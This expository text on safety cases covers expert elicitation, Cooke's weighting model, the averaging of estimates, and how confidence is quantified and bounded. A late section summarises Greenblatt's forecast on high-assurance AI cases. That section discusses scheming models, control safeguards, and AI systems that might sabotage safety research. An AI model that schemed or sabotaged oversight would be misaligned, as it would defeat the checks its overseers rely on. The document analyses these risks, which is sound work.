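Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, drew on psychology, economics and forecasting research to ask when an expert's estimate of risk deserves more weight than anyone else's. An expert might know facts that other people don't, understand what causes the outcome, or be good at forecasting. Some people do forecast political events unusually well, but major accidents are too rare for experts to learn much from them or for anyone to tell who is good at predicting them. The remaining reason is an understanding of causes, so Rae and Alexander conclude that experts plausibly merit special weight, but only for local causes that they understand well.

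In one experiment, insurance underwriters judged death rates of the kind they handled at work only slightly better than lay people did. Other research found that experts gave narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. But an earlier review of eight studies comparing experts with lay people found that none had measured accuracy, so much of the case against experts lacks evidence.

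A metallurgist can usefully estimate how fast a valve stem will corrode in seawater, but has no special expertise in predicting whether an offshore platform will burn down within thirty years. A developer can therefore ask specialists about the parts and calculate the overall risk from their answers. Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence on whether this improves accuracy. Errors in many small estimates may cancel out, but the model that combines them can be wrong, and a specialist may misunderstand which part of the problem a question refers to.

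### From the question to the final estimate

Suppose the platform's developer needs the probability that a newly designed shutdown valve will stick. The developer could ask each expert, "If crews fitted 1,000 of these valves, left them in seawater for five years and then signalled each one to close, how many would stick?" This is better than asking "How reliable is the valve?", which each expert may interpret differently. Asking for a count also avoids phrases such as "medium likelihood", to which people attach very different numbers.

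The briefing can also bias experts' answers. Experts given ten pages on corrosion and one on the electronics tend to give an answer dominated by corrosion, when they should treat the missing detail as a reason for more uncertainty. Letting them look for information themselves reduces this framing bias.

Before answering the real questions, the experts practise on questions whose answers the analyst knows, and then learn how often the true answer fell outside their ranges. This training is meant to reduce overconfidence, the most common fault in experts' estimates. However, researchers have tested it mostly on questions with known answers, so its value for forecasts is partly an assumption.

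Each expert then works alone, giving a lower and an upper bound before a best estimate. People who begin with a best estimate tend to anchor on it and set their bounds too close to it. Working alone stops a senior colleague's figure from becoming everyone's starting point.

Next the experts compare their reasons. One may have assumed that crews test the valve every month, and another that nobody touches it for five years. Discussion can resolve such differences, but it can also lead to groupthink. Groups are good at riddles, where everyone recognises the right answer once somebody says it. People can't recognise a correct risk estimate in the same way, so a confident person who is wrong may still persuade the others. A facilitator therefore draws out minority views, and the experts revise their estimates in private.

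Finally, the analyst combines the revised estimates using a rule chosen in advance, which removes the temptation to favour an expert whose estimate is convenient. The individual estimates should stay in the record, because wide disagreement among them is a reason to distrust any average.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, used a similar sequence, the IDEA protocol, in a four-year tournament on forecasting world events. They report that discussion left the dependence between participants' answers essentially unchanged, which is some reassurance that it did not just lead participants to make the same errors. However, the tournament questions usually resolved within a year, and few questions in a safety case resolve that quickly.

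### The Delphi method

Experts can also exchange views without meeting. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert sends an estimate and written reasons to a facilitator. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the estimates settle. Anonymity protects junior members from pressure and lets anyone change their mind without embarrassment. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

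Estimates in a Delphi panel often converge over the rounds, but Hanea and colleagues point out that convergence need not make them more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on circulating the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. Even then, experts who cannot talk directly find it harder to discover that they have read a question differently. An assessor who learns that a panel reached consensus therefore still has to ask what new evidence or argument led its members to change their estimates.

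### Earthquake panels for nuclear plants

American nuclear regulators wanted a more elaborate procedure after two large studies in the 1980s used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at plants in the central and eastern United States and reached significantly different results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose procedure is still called SSHAC. The NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describes how to run it.

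In a SSHAC study, a technical team evaluates all the relevant data, models and methods, and hears from outside specialists, some of whom argue for a particular model. The team then builds a distribution, rather than taking a vote, to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The distribution should show the best estimate and how far the evidence would allow a competent specialist to depart from it. A separate peer-review panel follows the work throughout and, at the end, writes a letter on whether the team considered the relevant evidence, avoided bias and justified its models.

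The four levels have the same aim, but the higher ones involve more people and more interaction. A level 3 study includes three workshops, one each on the available data, rival models and preliminary results. The choice of level depends largely on how much assurance the regulator needs. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, operators of American plants re-evaluated their earthquake hazards at level 3. NRC staff took part in a level 2 study of a narrower question, how the ground at a site alters the shaking. Every study reflects what people knew at the time, so analysts can later run a quick level 1 study with new data to decide whether to keep, revise or replace the earlier one.

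The NRC holds that a higher level makes the team more likely to capture the full range of defensible views. That range could still exclude the correct view, and the worst earthquakes are too rare for two decades of use to show how often this happens.

### When averaging helps

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100, and two experts estimate it at 80 and 130. Their errors are 20 and 30, so picking one estimate at random gives an average error of 25. The mean of the two estimates is 105, which is wrong by only 5, because one estimate is too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. If the experts instead say 120 and 130, both estimates are too high and the errors don't cancel. The mean is then 125, and its error of 25 is the same as the average error from picking one at random.

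Adding experts does not remove an error they all share. If every estimate is 20 too high because everyone learned from the same flawed handbook, and each expert also makes a personal error, typically of 30 in either direction, then the typical error of one expert is √(20² + 30²), or about 36. Averaging ten experts reduces it to about 22, and averaging a hundred to about 20.2, but no number of experts can bring it below 20. Nobody can detect the shared error from the estimates alone, and Rae and Alexander warn that trying to guess and correct it is likely to make matters worse.

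The choice of average matters a lot when probabilities are very small. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in a million, the ordinary mean is about 1 in 2,000, while the geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is about 1 in 32,000. The ordinary mean is more cautious because the higher estimate dominates it. An assessor should check which mean the developer used and whether they chose it before seeing the estimates.

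Researchers have proposed far more complicated ways to combine opinions, including neural networks, "fuzzy" algorithms and networks of conditional probabilities. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that any of them forecasts risk better than a simple combination. They cite a review of maritime accidents that found more than thirty papers using such networks with expert opinion. Most suggested that the networks made the results more objective, but none offered evidence that the results were more accurate. Some future method may do better, but for now a complicated calculation mainly makes it harder for an assessor to see where a number came from.

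### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights give a reckless expert as much influence as a careful one. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, the classical model, in which analysts first test the experts and then weight them by their results. Each expert answers test questions from their own field, often about ten, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they judge the true answer to have a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

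Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. With *N* questions, let *s*ₖ be the share of true answers that fell in range *k*, and *p*ₖ the share that should have. The analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

An empty range adds nothing to the sum. *T* is zero when the two sets of shares match, and grows as they diverge. The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

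Two experts, A and B, answer ten questions.

| | Lowest range | Second range | Third range | Highest range | *T* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

For A, the sum is 0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.5 ln 1.111, or about 0.075, and multiplying by 20 gives 1.50. The two middle ranges together form a 90 per cent interval. A's intervals contained the true value nine times out of ten, but B's did so only three times, so B was severely overconfident.

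An expert could achieve good calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so analysts also calculate an information score:

*I* = the average over all questions of Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

*r*ₖ is the fraction of the scale that range *k* covers. The scale for each question spans every expert's values and the true answer, with an extra 10 per cent at each end. Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 100. A scores 0.23 with values of 20, 50 and 80, and B scores 1.76 with values of 45, 50 and 55. For simplicity, let these scores also be their averages over the ten questions.

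An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, which is about 0.15 for A and 0.00017 for B. A therefore gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, even though B's information score is nearly eight times higher. The analyst also gives no weight to experts whose *C* falls below a cut-off, which is chosen so that the combined opinion scores best on the test questions. Any cut-off above 0.0001 would exclude B. If A puts the chance that a seal will leak at 10 per cent and B puts it at 1 per cent, equal weights give 5.5 per cent and Cooke's weights give almost exactly 10 per cent.

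The calculation assumes that the test questions are independent. If all ten concern rainfall in neighbouring regions during the same unusually wet year, a well-calibrated expert can miss most of them because of a single surprise. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5 per cent of calibrated experts rejected up to 68 per cent. The simplest correction is to reduce *N* to the number of independent questions carrying the same information. If A and B's ten questions are equivalent to only five independent ones, B's calibration score rises to about 0.014 and B's weight, before any cut-off, to about 11 per cent. In three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried the information of 11 to 13 independent ones, though the results for individual experts depended on how he modelled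 the dependence.

### The dispute over weighting experts

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefit, because nobody has a reliable and valid measure of how much an expert knows about the subject. Rae and Alexander summarise the objection with an example: a person who knows little about valves but is good at stating uncertainty could outscore a valve specialist who is more accurate but overconfident. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think experts who are well calibrated on the test questions would not be on the real ones. In his formal reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) also objects that his critics ignored a large body of public data on experts' performance. The title of their rejoinder, *There is Data, and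 then there is Data* (Bolger and Rowe, 2015), goes on to state that only experimental evidence will settle the question.

The data show that experts differ in calibration. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies with 516 experts, of whom only 133 passed a calibration test at the 5 per cent level. To test whether the differences were luck, they shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

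Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether weighting experts by performance improves the combined estimate. They calculated weights from about 80 per cent of each study's test questions and scored the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good. The 2019 analysis raised the count to 42 of 49.

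But the score on which performance weights won multiplies calibration by information, and on calibration alone equal weights did better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won because they produced narrower distributions, which is a doubtful advantage in a safety case, where a distribution that is too narrow can leave out the dangerous values. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes a related criticism of Cooke's earlier comparisons, which judged the methods by the same formula that set the weights. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies that avoids this problem. It found that the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. But those predictions came from splitting the same few dozen studies in many ways, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent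 predictions would be.

The weights can also change sharply depending on which test questions are used. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights leaving out every possible set of three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had all the weight in some recalculations and none in others. If a developer chose the test questions, an assessor has good reason to repeat the calculation with a few removed.

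These results do not answer Bolger and Rowe's deeper objection, because every test used questions whose answers somebody could look up or wait for, and a safety case needs elicitation where no such answer exists. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shares some of their doubts about test questions but rejects their view that policymakers need a single combined estimate. An assessor can follow Morgan by running the safety analysis separately with each expert's figures. If the system is acceptable on all of them, the choice of weights does not matter. If it is acceptable only on the most optimistic expert's figures, the approver should know that before seeing any average.

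### Errors too large to average out

Averaging also works badly when a few estimates are wildly wrong. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 10,189 estimates by 698 experts on 40 panels, measuring each error as a multiple of the true value. The errors were very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous ones were so frequent that the average error did not stabilise as more estimates were added. One panel's averaged estimate was wrong by a factor of about 100 million. Averaging the experts' middle estimates was barely better than picking an expert at random, and larger panels tended to have larger errors.

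The analyst can avoid much of this by combining the same experts' full probability distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. If three experts estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 1,000,000, the mean of their estimates is over 333,000. In the combined distribution, the expert with the extreme estimate supplies only a third of the total probability, so the median stays near the other two estimates. In a related set of 49 panels, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value. Combining distributions with equal weights reduced the mean error to 3.8 times the true value, and using performance weights reduced it further to 2.2 times.

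Most of that gain came from combining distributions, which requires no test questions, but the proportions depend on how one measures the error. In the 2019 analysis, combining distributions with equal weights improved on averaged medians by 29 per cent, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 58 per cent.

Cooke's 2025 measure can also give overestimates much larger errors than underestimates, which is a problem for safety work. A positive quantity cannot be underestimated by more than 100 per cent, but there is no limit on an overestimate. An expert who says one in a million when the truth is one in 1,000 has an error of just under 1, while the opposite mistake has an error of 999. A regulator would be far more worried by the underestimate. Cooke's figures are a strong warning against averaging raw estimates, but they do not show which method best avoids dangerous underestimates.

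In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) uses simulations to show why such averages fail to converge, and advises analysts never to combine single-number estimates from several experts. This is compatible with Rae and Alexander's support for simple averaging, because the average's error is no larger than the expected error of a randomly chosen expert, but can still be very large if that expert may be wrong by a factor of a million. When experts gave full distributions, larger and more diverse panels had better overall calibration.

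In the 2025 data, agreement within a panel did not indicate how well the panel performed. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be the better experts on well-calibrated panels and the worse ones on badly calibrated panels. A developer who reports that the experts were unanimous therefore still has to show that they had good reasons.

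### Language models as a Delphi panel

Lorenz and Fritz tried to make Delphi cheaper by replacing the human panel with language models. They gave a model five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and had it produce a separate estimate with reasons in each role. A model acting as mediator then summarised the answers without attributing them, and the five simulated experts revised their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz ran the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

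Lorenz and Fritz could not check estimates of real-world risk, so they began with quantities they could check. Three published benchmarks record how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The researchers hid one result at a time and had the panel of models estimate it from the others. The correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.87 and 0.95. On one benchmark it was already about 0.82 when the models saw only numbers and no names, so much of that correlation could have come from filling in a numerical pattern. On another it rose from around zero to more than 0.85 once the researchers added descriptions of the agents and tasks, which is better evidence that the models used relevant knowledge.

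A high correlation does not show that a panel is well calibrated. A panel that overestimated every success rate by 20 percentage points would have a perfect correlation but be a poor source of probabilities for a safety case.

The second test used an earlier study in which two panels of human experts estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware. The panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. GPT-5.1's must therefore have differed from the second panel's by at least 11.6 points on average. Closeness to the first panel is weak evidence of accuracy, because panels that far apart cannot both be accurate and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

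The five roles seem to have added little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced them with five identical "superforecasters", the combined estimates moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude. They take this as a sign that the Delphi structure, not the roles, accounts for most of the panel's calibration. But this test varied only the roles, so it cannot show what the structure contributed. Another possible explanation is that five roles played by one model have nearly the same knowledge and make the same mistakes, in which case averaging their estimates would do little to correct those mistakes.

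Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that they tested only two families of models in one field, and that benchmarks leave out much of what happens in a real attack, such as how defenders respond. They recommend panels of models as a complement to human experts where the stakes are high, and some researchers modelling cyber risk have already used the two side by side. The most useful feature may be that an analyst can question a model as often as necessary. The analyst can remove one piece of evidence at a time, repeat the exercise to find out which pieces change the estimate, and then spend the human experts' limited time on those.

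## Deciding how much confidence is enough

Suppose two developers each claim that a protective system will fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. One has run thousands of realistic tests, and the other can only describe how carefully its engineers worked. The tests give an assessor more reason to believe the first claim. Confidence is how strongly a safety case justifies believing its claim, and an approver needs to know both the confidence and the risk.

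At Sizewell B, the original requirement for the computer-based protection system was a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. According to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review then found that 10⁻³ would be enough for the plant as a whole, and the regulators accepted that. But it was never clear how confident anyone was in either figure, how confident the regulators needed to be, or what to do about the remaining chance that the figure was wrong. A study group later discussed a companion to the ALARP principle that would also require duty-holders to be as confident as reasonably practicable.

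Low confidence also raises the risk, because if an expert puts a failure probability at 0.003, the true value can't be much lower in absolute terms but can be far higher. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) model an expert who thinks 0.003 is the most likely value but is only 67 per cent sure that the true value is below 0.01. Averaged over all the values the expert considers possible, the failure probability is about 0.01. They also asked 12 experts to assess a safety system. Three doubted it and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 per cent confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet their answers implied an average failure rate of about one in 100.

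### A conservative bound

Experts find it hard to describe the whole range of their beliefs, but they may be willing to state one point on it, such as 99 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the worst risk compatible with a statement like this. Let *y* be the claimed limit and *x* the doubt, meaning the probability that the limit is wrong. In the worst case:

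- with probability 1 − *x* the claim is true, and the system fails as often as the claim allows, with probability *y*;
- with probability *x* the claim is false, and the system fails every time.

The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is therefore at most

(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

Suppose a plant needs a failure probability no higher than 10⁻³ and the expert offers a claim ten times stronger, 10⁻⁴. If *x* is the expert's doubt about that claim, setting *x* + 0.0001 − 0.0001*x* equal to 0.001 gives *x* ≈ 0.0009, so the expert must be 99.91 per cent confident. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about one in 100, even if the expert claims that the system is perfect. To support a bound of 10⁻⁵, the expert would need more than 99.999 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe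 them if they did.

The bound is severe because it assumes that the system is certain to fail if the claim is false. If the expert could show that the 10⁻⁴ claim was wrong by at most a factor of 100, 91 per cent confidence would be enough to rely on 10⁻³. Such a limit on the error is harder to defend, but a safety case often contains material that could support one. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims 10⁻⁷ and can argue from other facts that the figure is 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim is wrong. If the developer is 99 per cent confident in the main claim and certain of the backup, the bound on the probability of failure falls from about one in 100 to about one in 900,000. Regulators like to see such backup claims, and Strigini thinks they are right to.

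Testing also improves the bound quickly. Bishop and colleagues take an expert who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the upper bound on the probability of failure on a demand is about one in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, it is about one in 1,750, because a system that failed on most demands would almost certainly have failed by then. This assumes that the tests are realistic and that no failures are missed. More testing can never bring the bound below one in 2,000, because the expert has not said how far below that limit the true figure might be. If the expert also sees a 50 per cent chance that the system has no faults, the bound after 50 demands is about one in 3,100. These bounds apply to a single demand, and a claim about surviving a lifetime of demands needs a separate calculation.

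### Adding another line of argument

Developers can also raise confidence by supporting the same claim with separate evidence, which safety engineers call a multi-legged argument. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which a fault could cause to run with unpredictable results. Suppose testing gives 95 per cent confidence in this claim and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90 per cent, leaving doubts of 5 and 10 per cent. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both lines of argument fail is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent.

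If the static analysis addresses only doubts that testing has already removed, confidence stays at 95 per cent. The uncertainty is greater for weaker arguments. Two arguments that each give 49 per cent confidence could together give anything from 49 to 98 per cent, depending on how much they overlap.

Shared assumptions are the usual cause of overlap. Suppose both arguments rely on the same specification, which has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and that this 2 per cent is already included in the 5 and 10 per cent doubts. A wrong specification would defeat both arguments. Even if they are otherwise independent, the combined doubt is about 2.2 per cent, more than four times the 0.5 per cent given by simple multiplication. An assessor can look for shared assumptions by listing the documents, tools and people on which both arguments depend.

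Bloomfield and Rushby allow for doubt about whether the arguments are independent by multiplying the combined confidence by the confidence in their independence. If confidence in independence is 90 per cent, the result is just under 90 per cent, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. This seems too harsh, because the test results are still worth something if the arguments overlap. Weighting 99.5 per cent confidence by the chance that the arguments are independent, and 95 per cent by the chance that they overlap completely, gives about 99 per cent.

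### Carrying confidence up the argument

A full safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and researchers have proposed several ways to work out how doubts at the lowest level should affect confidence in the top-level claim.

A Bayesian network can represent shared assumptions. The analyst draws the claims and their common causes as points, joins them with arrows and supplies the probability of each given the points that lead to it. In an example with invented numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby model a program and the procedure for marking its tests, both derived from the same specification. A faulty program passes the tests 33 per cent of the time. If the developers first confirm that the specification is testable, the figure falls to 13 per cent. The network shows where more evidence would help, but somebody has to supply all the conditional probabilities, and an analyst cannot extract the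 dependencies from the safety case automatically.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. If the evidence gives 60 per cent support to the claim that a brake is safe and 10 per cent to the claim that it is unsafe, the other 30 per cent supports neither. Belief that the brake is safe is then 60 per cent, and its plausibility, the most belief the evidence allows, is 90 per cent. The gap shows how much the assessor doesn't know, which a single probability of 75 per cent would hide. Combining evidence is difficult because researchers have proposed many rules for doing it, and these give different answers.

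Baconian counting records how many of the known reasons for doubt the developer has removed, without using probabilities. It suits the approach in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015), which treats confidence as the absence of doubt. Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, objects that a score of "three out of four" means little unless the reader knows what the four doubts were and how thoroughly competent people had searched for others. The remaining doubt might be serious enough to defeat the safety case. A developer who searches harder and finds six more doubts may also end up with a better case despite a worse score.

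Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only for cases that already meet Assurance 2.0's requirement that no credible doubt could change the decision. They do this mainly to compare arguments and find their weak parts. They used to apply the same formula at every step, but now choose one according to how the lower claims support the claim above.

| How the claims support the one above | Calculation | Result |
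|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how their doubts are related | Add the doubts and subtract from 1 | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each independently supports the whole claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 99.7% |

The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the inputs, so an assessor should check it before arguing about whether confidence in a claim should be 80 or 85 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby use the average for separate hazards, weighting each by its share of the risk. The result is roughly how much of the risk the case has dealt with. It should not be read as the probability that every hazard is under control, which is much lower if the doubts are independent.

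### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016), is the most thorough test of such methods. It identified 12 techniques in 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Only two came with any empirical evidence. One had an experiment with 31 master's students, but the same answers were used to set the technique's parameters and to test it. The other had a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not measure accuracy.

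Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs but kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could accuse them of misusing a technique. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques. They had no suitable worked example for the other three.

In six techniques, good evidence could hide bad evidence. One scored the support for a claim from 0 to 1 and gave an argument about 21 hazards a score of 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway cut the score for one hazard's evidence from 0.80 to 0.05, as if the verification had failed, the overall score fell only to 0.77. An approver who saw 0.77 would have little reason to investigate the failure.

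Three techniques were sensitive to how the analyst divided up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway took the same argument, with its one bad piece of evidence, and merged 19 of the other hazards into one. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.08, although neither the system nor the knowledge about it had changed.

Other failures were specific to one technique. In one, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in safety only from 90 to 86 per cent. Another could give a hazard log a high trustworthiness rating when two incompetent engineers had compiled and checked it, because the rating depended on whether there was information on their competence, not on whether they were competent.

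Proponents can reply that a method that fails on extreme cases may still work well on ordinary ones. That is possible, but showing it requires studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments, and the papers contained none. Proponents can also say that decision-makers need some measure of confidence and that a systematic one is better than a hunch. Graydon and Holloway answer that a systematic method can still be wrong, and that people may trust a number more than an equally uncertain verbal judgement.

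Bloomfield and Rushby have a better reply, at least for their own method. An argument with almost worthless evidence for one hazard would fail their logical review, so nobody would calculate its overall confidence. They also multiply by confidence in the completeness of the hazard list. In that example, if this confidence fell to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety would fall from about 90 per cent to 0.09 per cent. This deals with the extreme cases, but largely because human reviewers catch the problem before the calculation starts. An average can still hide a weakness that they miss. If 19 equally weighted claims have 99 per cent confidence and one has 80 per cent, the average is 98 per cent. Assessors who use the method therefore need to look at the lowest figures as well as the final one. Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with theory and worked examples, which do not meet Graydon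 and Holloway's demand for evidence that such figures are trustworthy.

Many practitioners share these doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

### Numbers for an AI cyber-misuse case

In 2025 Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a safety case for advanced AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* takes a published template arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks, and fills in part of it with hypothetical details. One claim is that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within the next five days and shutting the model down within one more.

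They estimated confidence in these steps at 48, 81 and 56 per cent. The doubts add up to more than 100 per cent, so the more conservative of the formulas then available gave zero confidence in the seven-day claim. Multiplying the confidences gives about 22 per cent, and Bloomfield and Rushby also got 22 per cent when they later reworked the example with their newer method. Multiplying was correct because the estimates already allowed for each step's dependence on the one before, so the low result came from the estimates rather than from a crude formula.

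Barrett, Fox and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent confidence, and found that a fragment with only seven components needed about 99.3 per cent in each. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 100 independent components, all of which must hold, would need about 99.95 per cent in each. Few people could defend such a figure for a prediction about how quickly a company will notice a new kind of attack. A developer's private estimates are also hard for an outsider to reproduce. To make the estimates more transparent, the team proposed using a panel of language models to supply the probabilities, but the panel's estimates can still be wrong even if they are repeatable.

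The calculation assumed that every component was necessary. The team points out that separate arguments for the same claim, or a case whose main claim states a probability, might give higher confidence. They still recommend assessing confidence, because trying to justify the numbers exposed weaknesses that a developer could fix. For example, a developer who saw the 48 per cent figure would know to improve attack detection before rehearsing the shutdown again.

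### Could AI companies make high-assurance cases in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a high-assurance safety case as an auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. As a rough standard, he suggests a total risk below 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. In early 2025 he estimated that if, within four years, companies built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, the chance that they would succeed in making such cases was under 20 per cent. He also expected that no company would hold back on its own just because it could not make one.

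Part of his reasoning is that a company would probably have to protect its models from theft by the most capable states, even in their most determined operations. He thinks no company is likely to manage this in four years without crippling its productivity.

The other main obstacle is scheming, the danger that DeepMind's case addressed. Greenblatt thought favourable evidence could reduce the probability of scheming to about 3 per cent, but he gave only a 15 per cent chance of getting evidence that good. Even then, the company would need to cut the risk roughly twelvefold. It might try to do so through control, meaning safeguards that work even if the model is scheming, but he saw perhaps a 40 per cent chance that control could not achieve even a tenfold reduction at a tolerable cost. He also points out that a company may be unable to show that a model is safe even when it probably is. Experts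 might give a model an 80 per cent chance of being safe and have no way to find out whether they are right.

The conservative bound supports this part of his argument. If a wrong safety case meant certain catastrophe, a 0.25 per cent limit would require at least 99.75 per cent confidence in the case. If a wrong case led to catastrophe only one time in ten, 97.5 per cent might be enough, but somebody would have to justify the one-in-ten estimate.

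Earlier AI systems might do much of the safety research. Greenblatt estimates that, under optimistic assumptions, they would add about six years' worth of work. Five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases, because they could sabotage the research if they were scheming. If AI speeds up research more than he assumed, safety teams will get more done, but dangerous systems may also arrive sooner.

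The forecast is uncertain, partly because its probabilities are one researcher's judgements. Greenblatt says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on people's prior beliefs, and someone who started with a much lower probability would need much less evidence. The outlook could also change if researchers made a breakthrough in understanding how models work, or if governments or an agreement between companies gave everyone more time, though he thinks all of these are unlikely within four years. He also chose the 0.25 per cent standard himself. He considers a case for 5 per cent risk more feasible, though it would probably need the same security.

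He expects that companies would go ahead anyway, mainly because of competition. Completing the case could take many years, and pausing alone for that long could ruin a company. He adds that a more responsible company might reduce overall risk by continuing to compete. But a company's leaders are poorly placed to judge whether theirs is the responsible one, and a rival can use the same reasoning. If this part of the forecast is right, a requirement for high confidence will have little effect unless it binds all the leading companies.

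### Choosing a number, a category or a list of doubts

The best way to report confidence depends on what the approver will do with it. A number is appropriate if somebody has to calculate with it and can show where it came from. A category works if the approver is deciding how much scrutiny or protection a system should get. If the main worry is that the argument itself may be wrong, the approver needs a list of doubts.

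A plant designer who combines the failure probabilities of two protection systems needs numerical estimates, which thousands of realistic tests can provide. The report should state the claim, the confidence in it and the worst that could happen if the claim is false. The analyst should then repeat the calculation with the least favourable inputs that a competent critic could defend. If this changes the decision, the analyst should add the disputed inputs to the list of doubts.

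Categories let an organisation treat hundreds of components consistently without claiming to know each one's failure rate. Each category needs a written description of the evidence it requires, and nobody should do arithmetic with the labels. One widely used standard for safety-related electronics lets developers combine two independent components at one level to claim the next level up. Graydon finds this rule intuitive but knows of no evidence that it is valid in every setting where people apply the standard.

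For novel systems, including most advanced AI, the approver usually needs the review's list of open and accepted doubts. Numbers can still help to decide which doubt to investigate next. If the calculated confidence is high but the list contains an unresolved doubt that could reverse the decision, the approver should act on the doubt rather than the number.

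## Making and recording the approval decision

After the review, a person or committee with authority over the system has to decide whether it may operate. This approver can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. The approver usually has to decide before every doubt is resolved, and while other people are waiting to use the system.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Normally the duty-holder has to show that the system is safe enough, rather than an objector having to show that it is dangerous.

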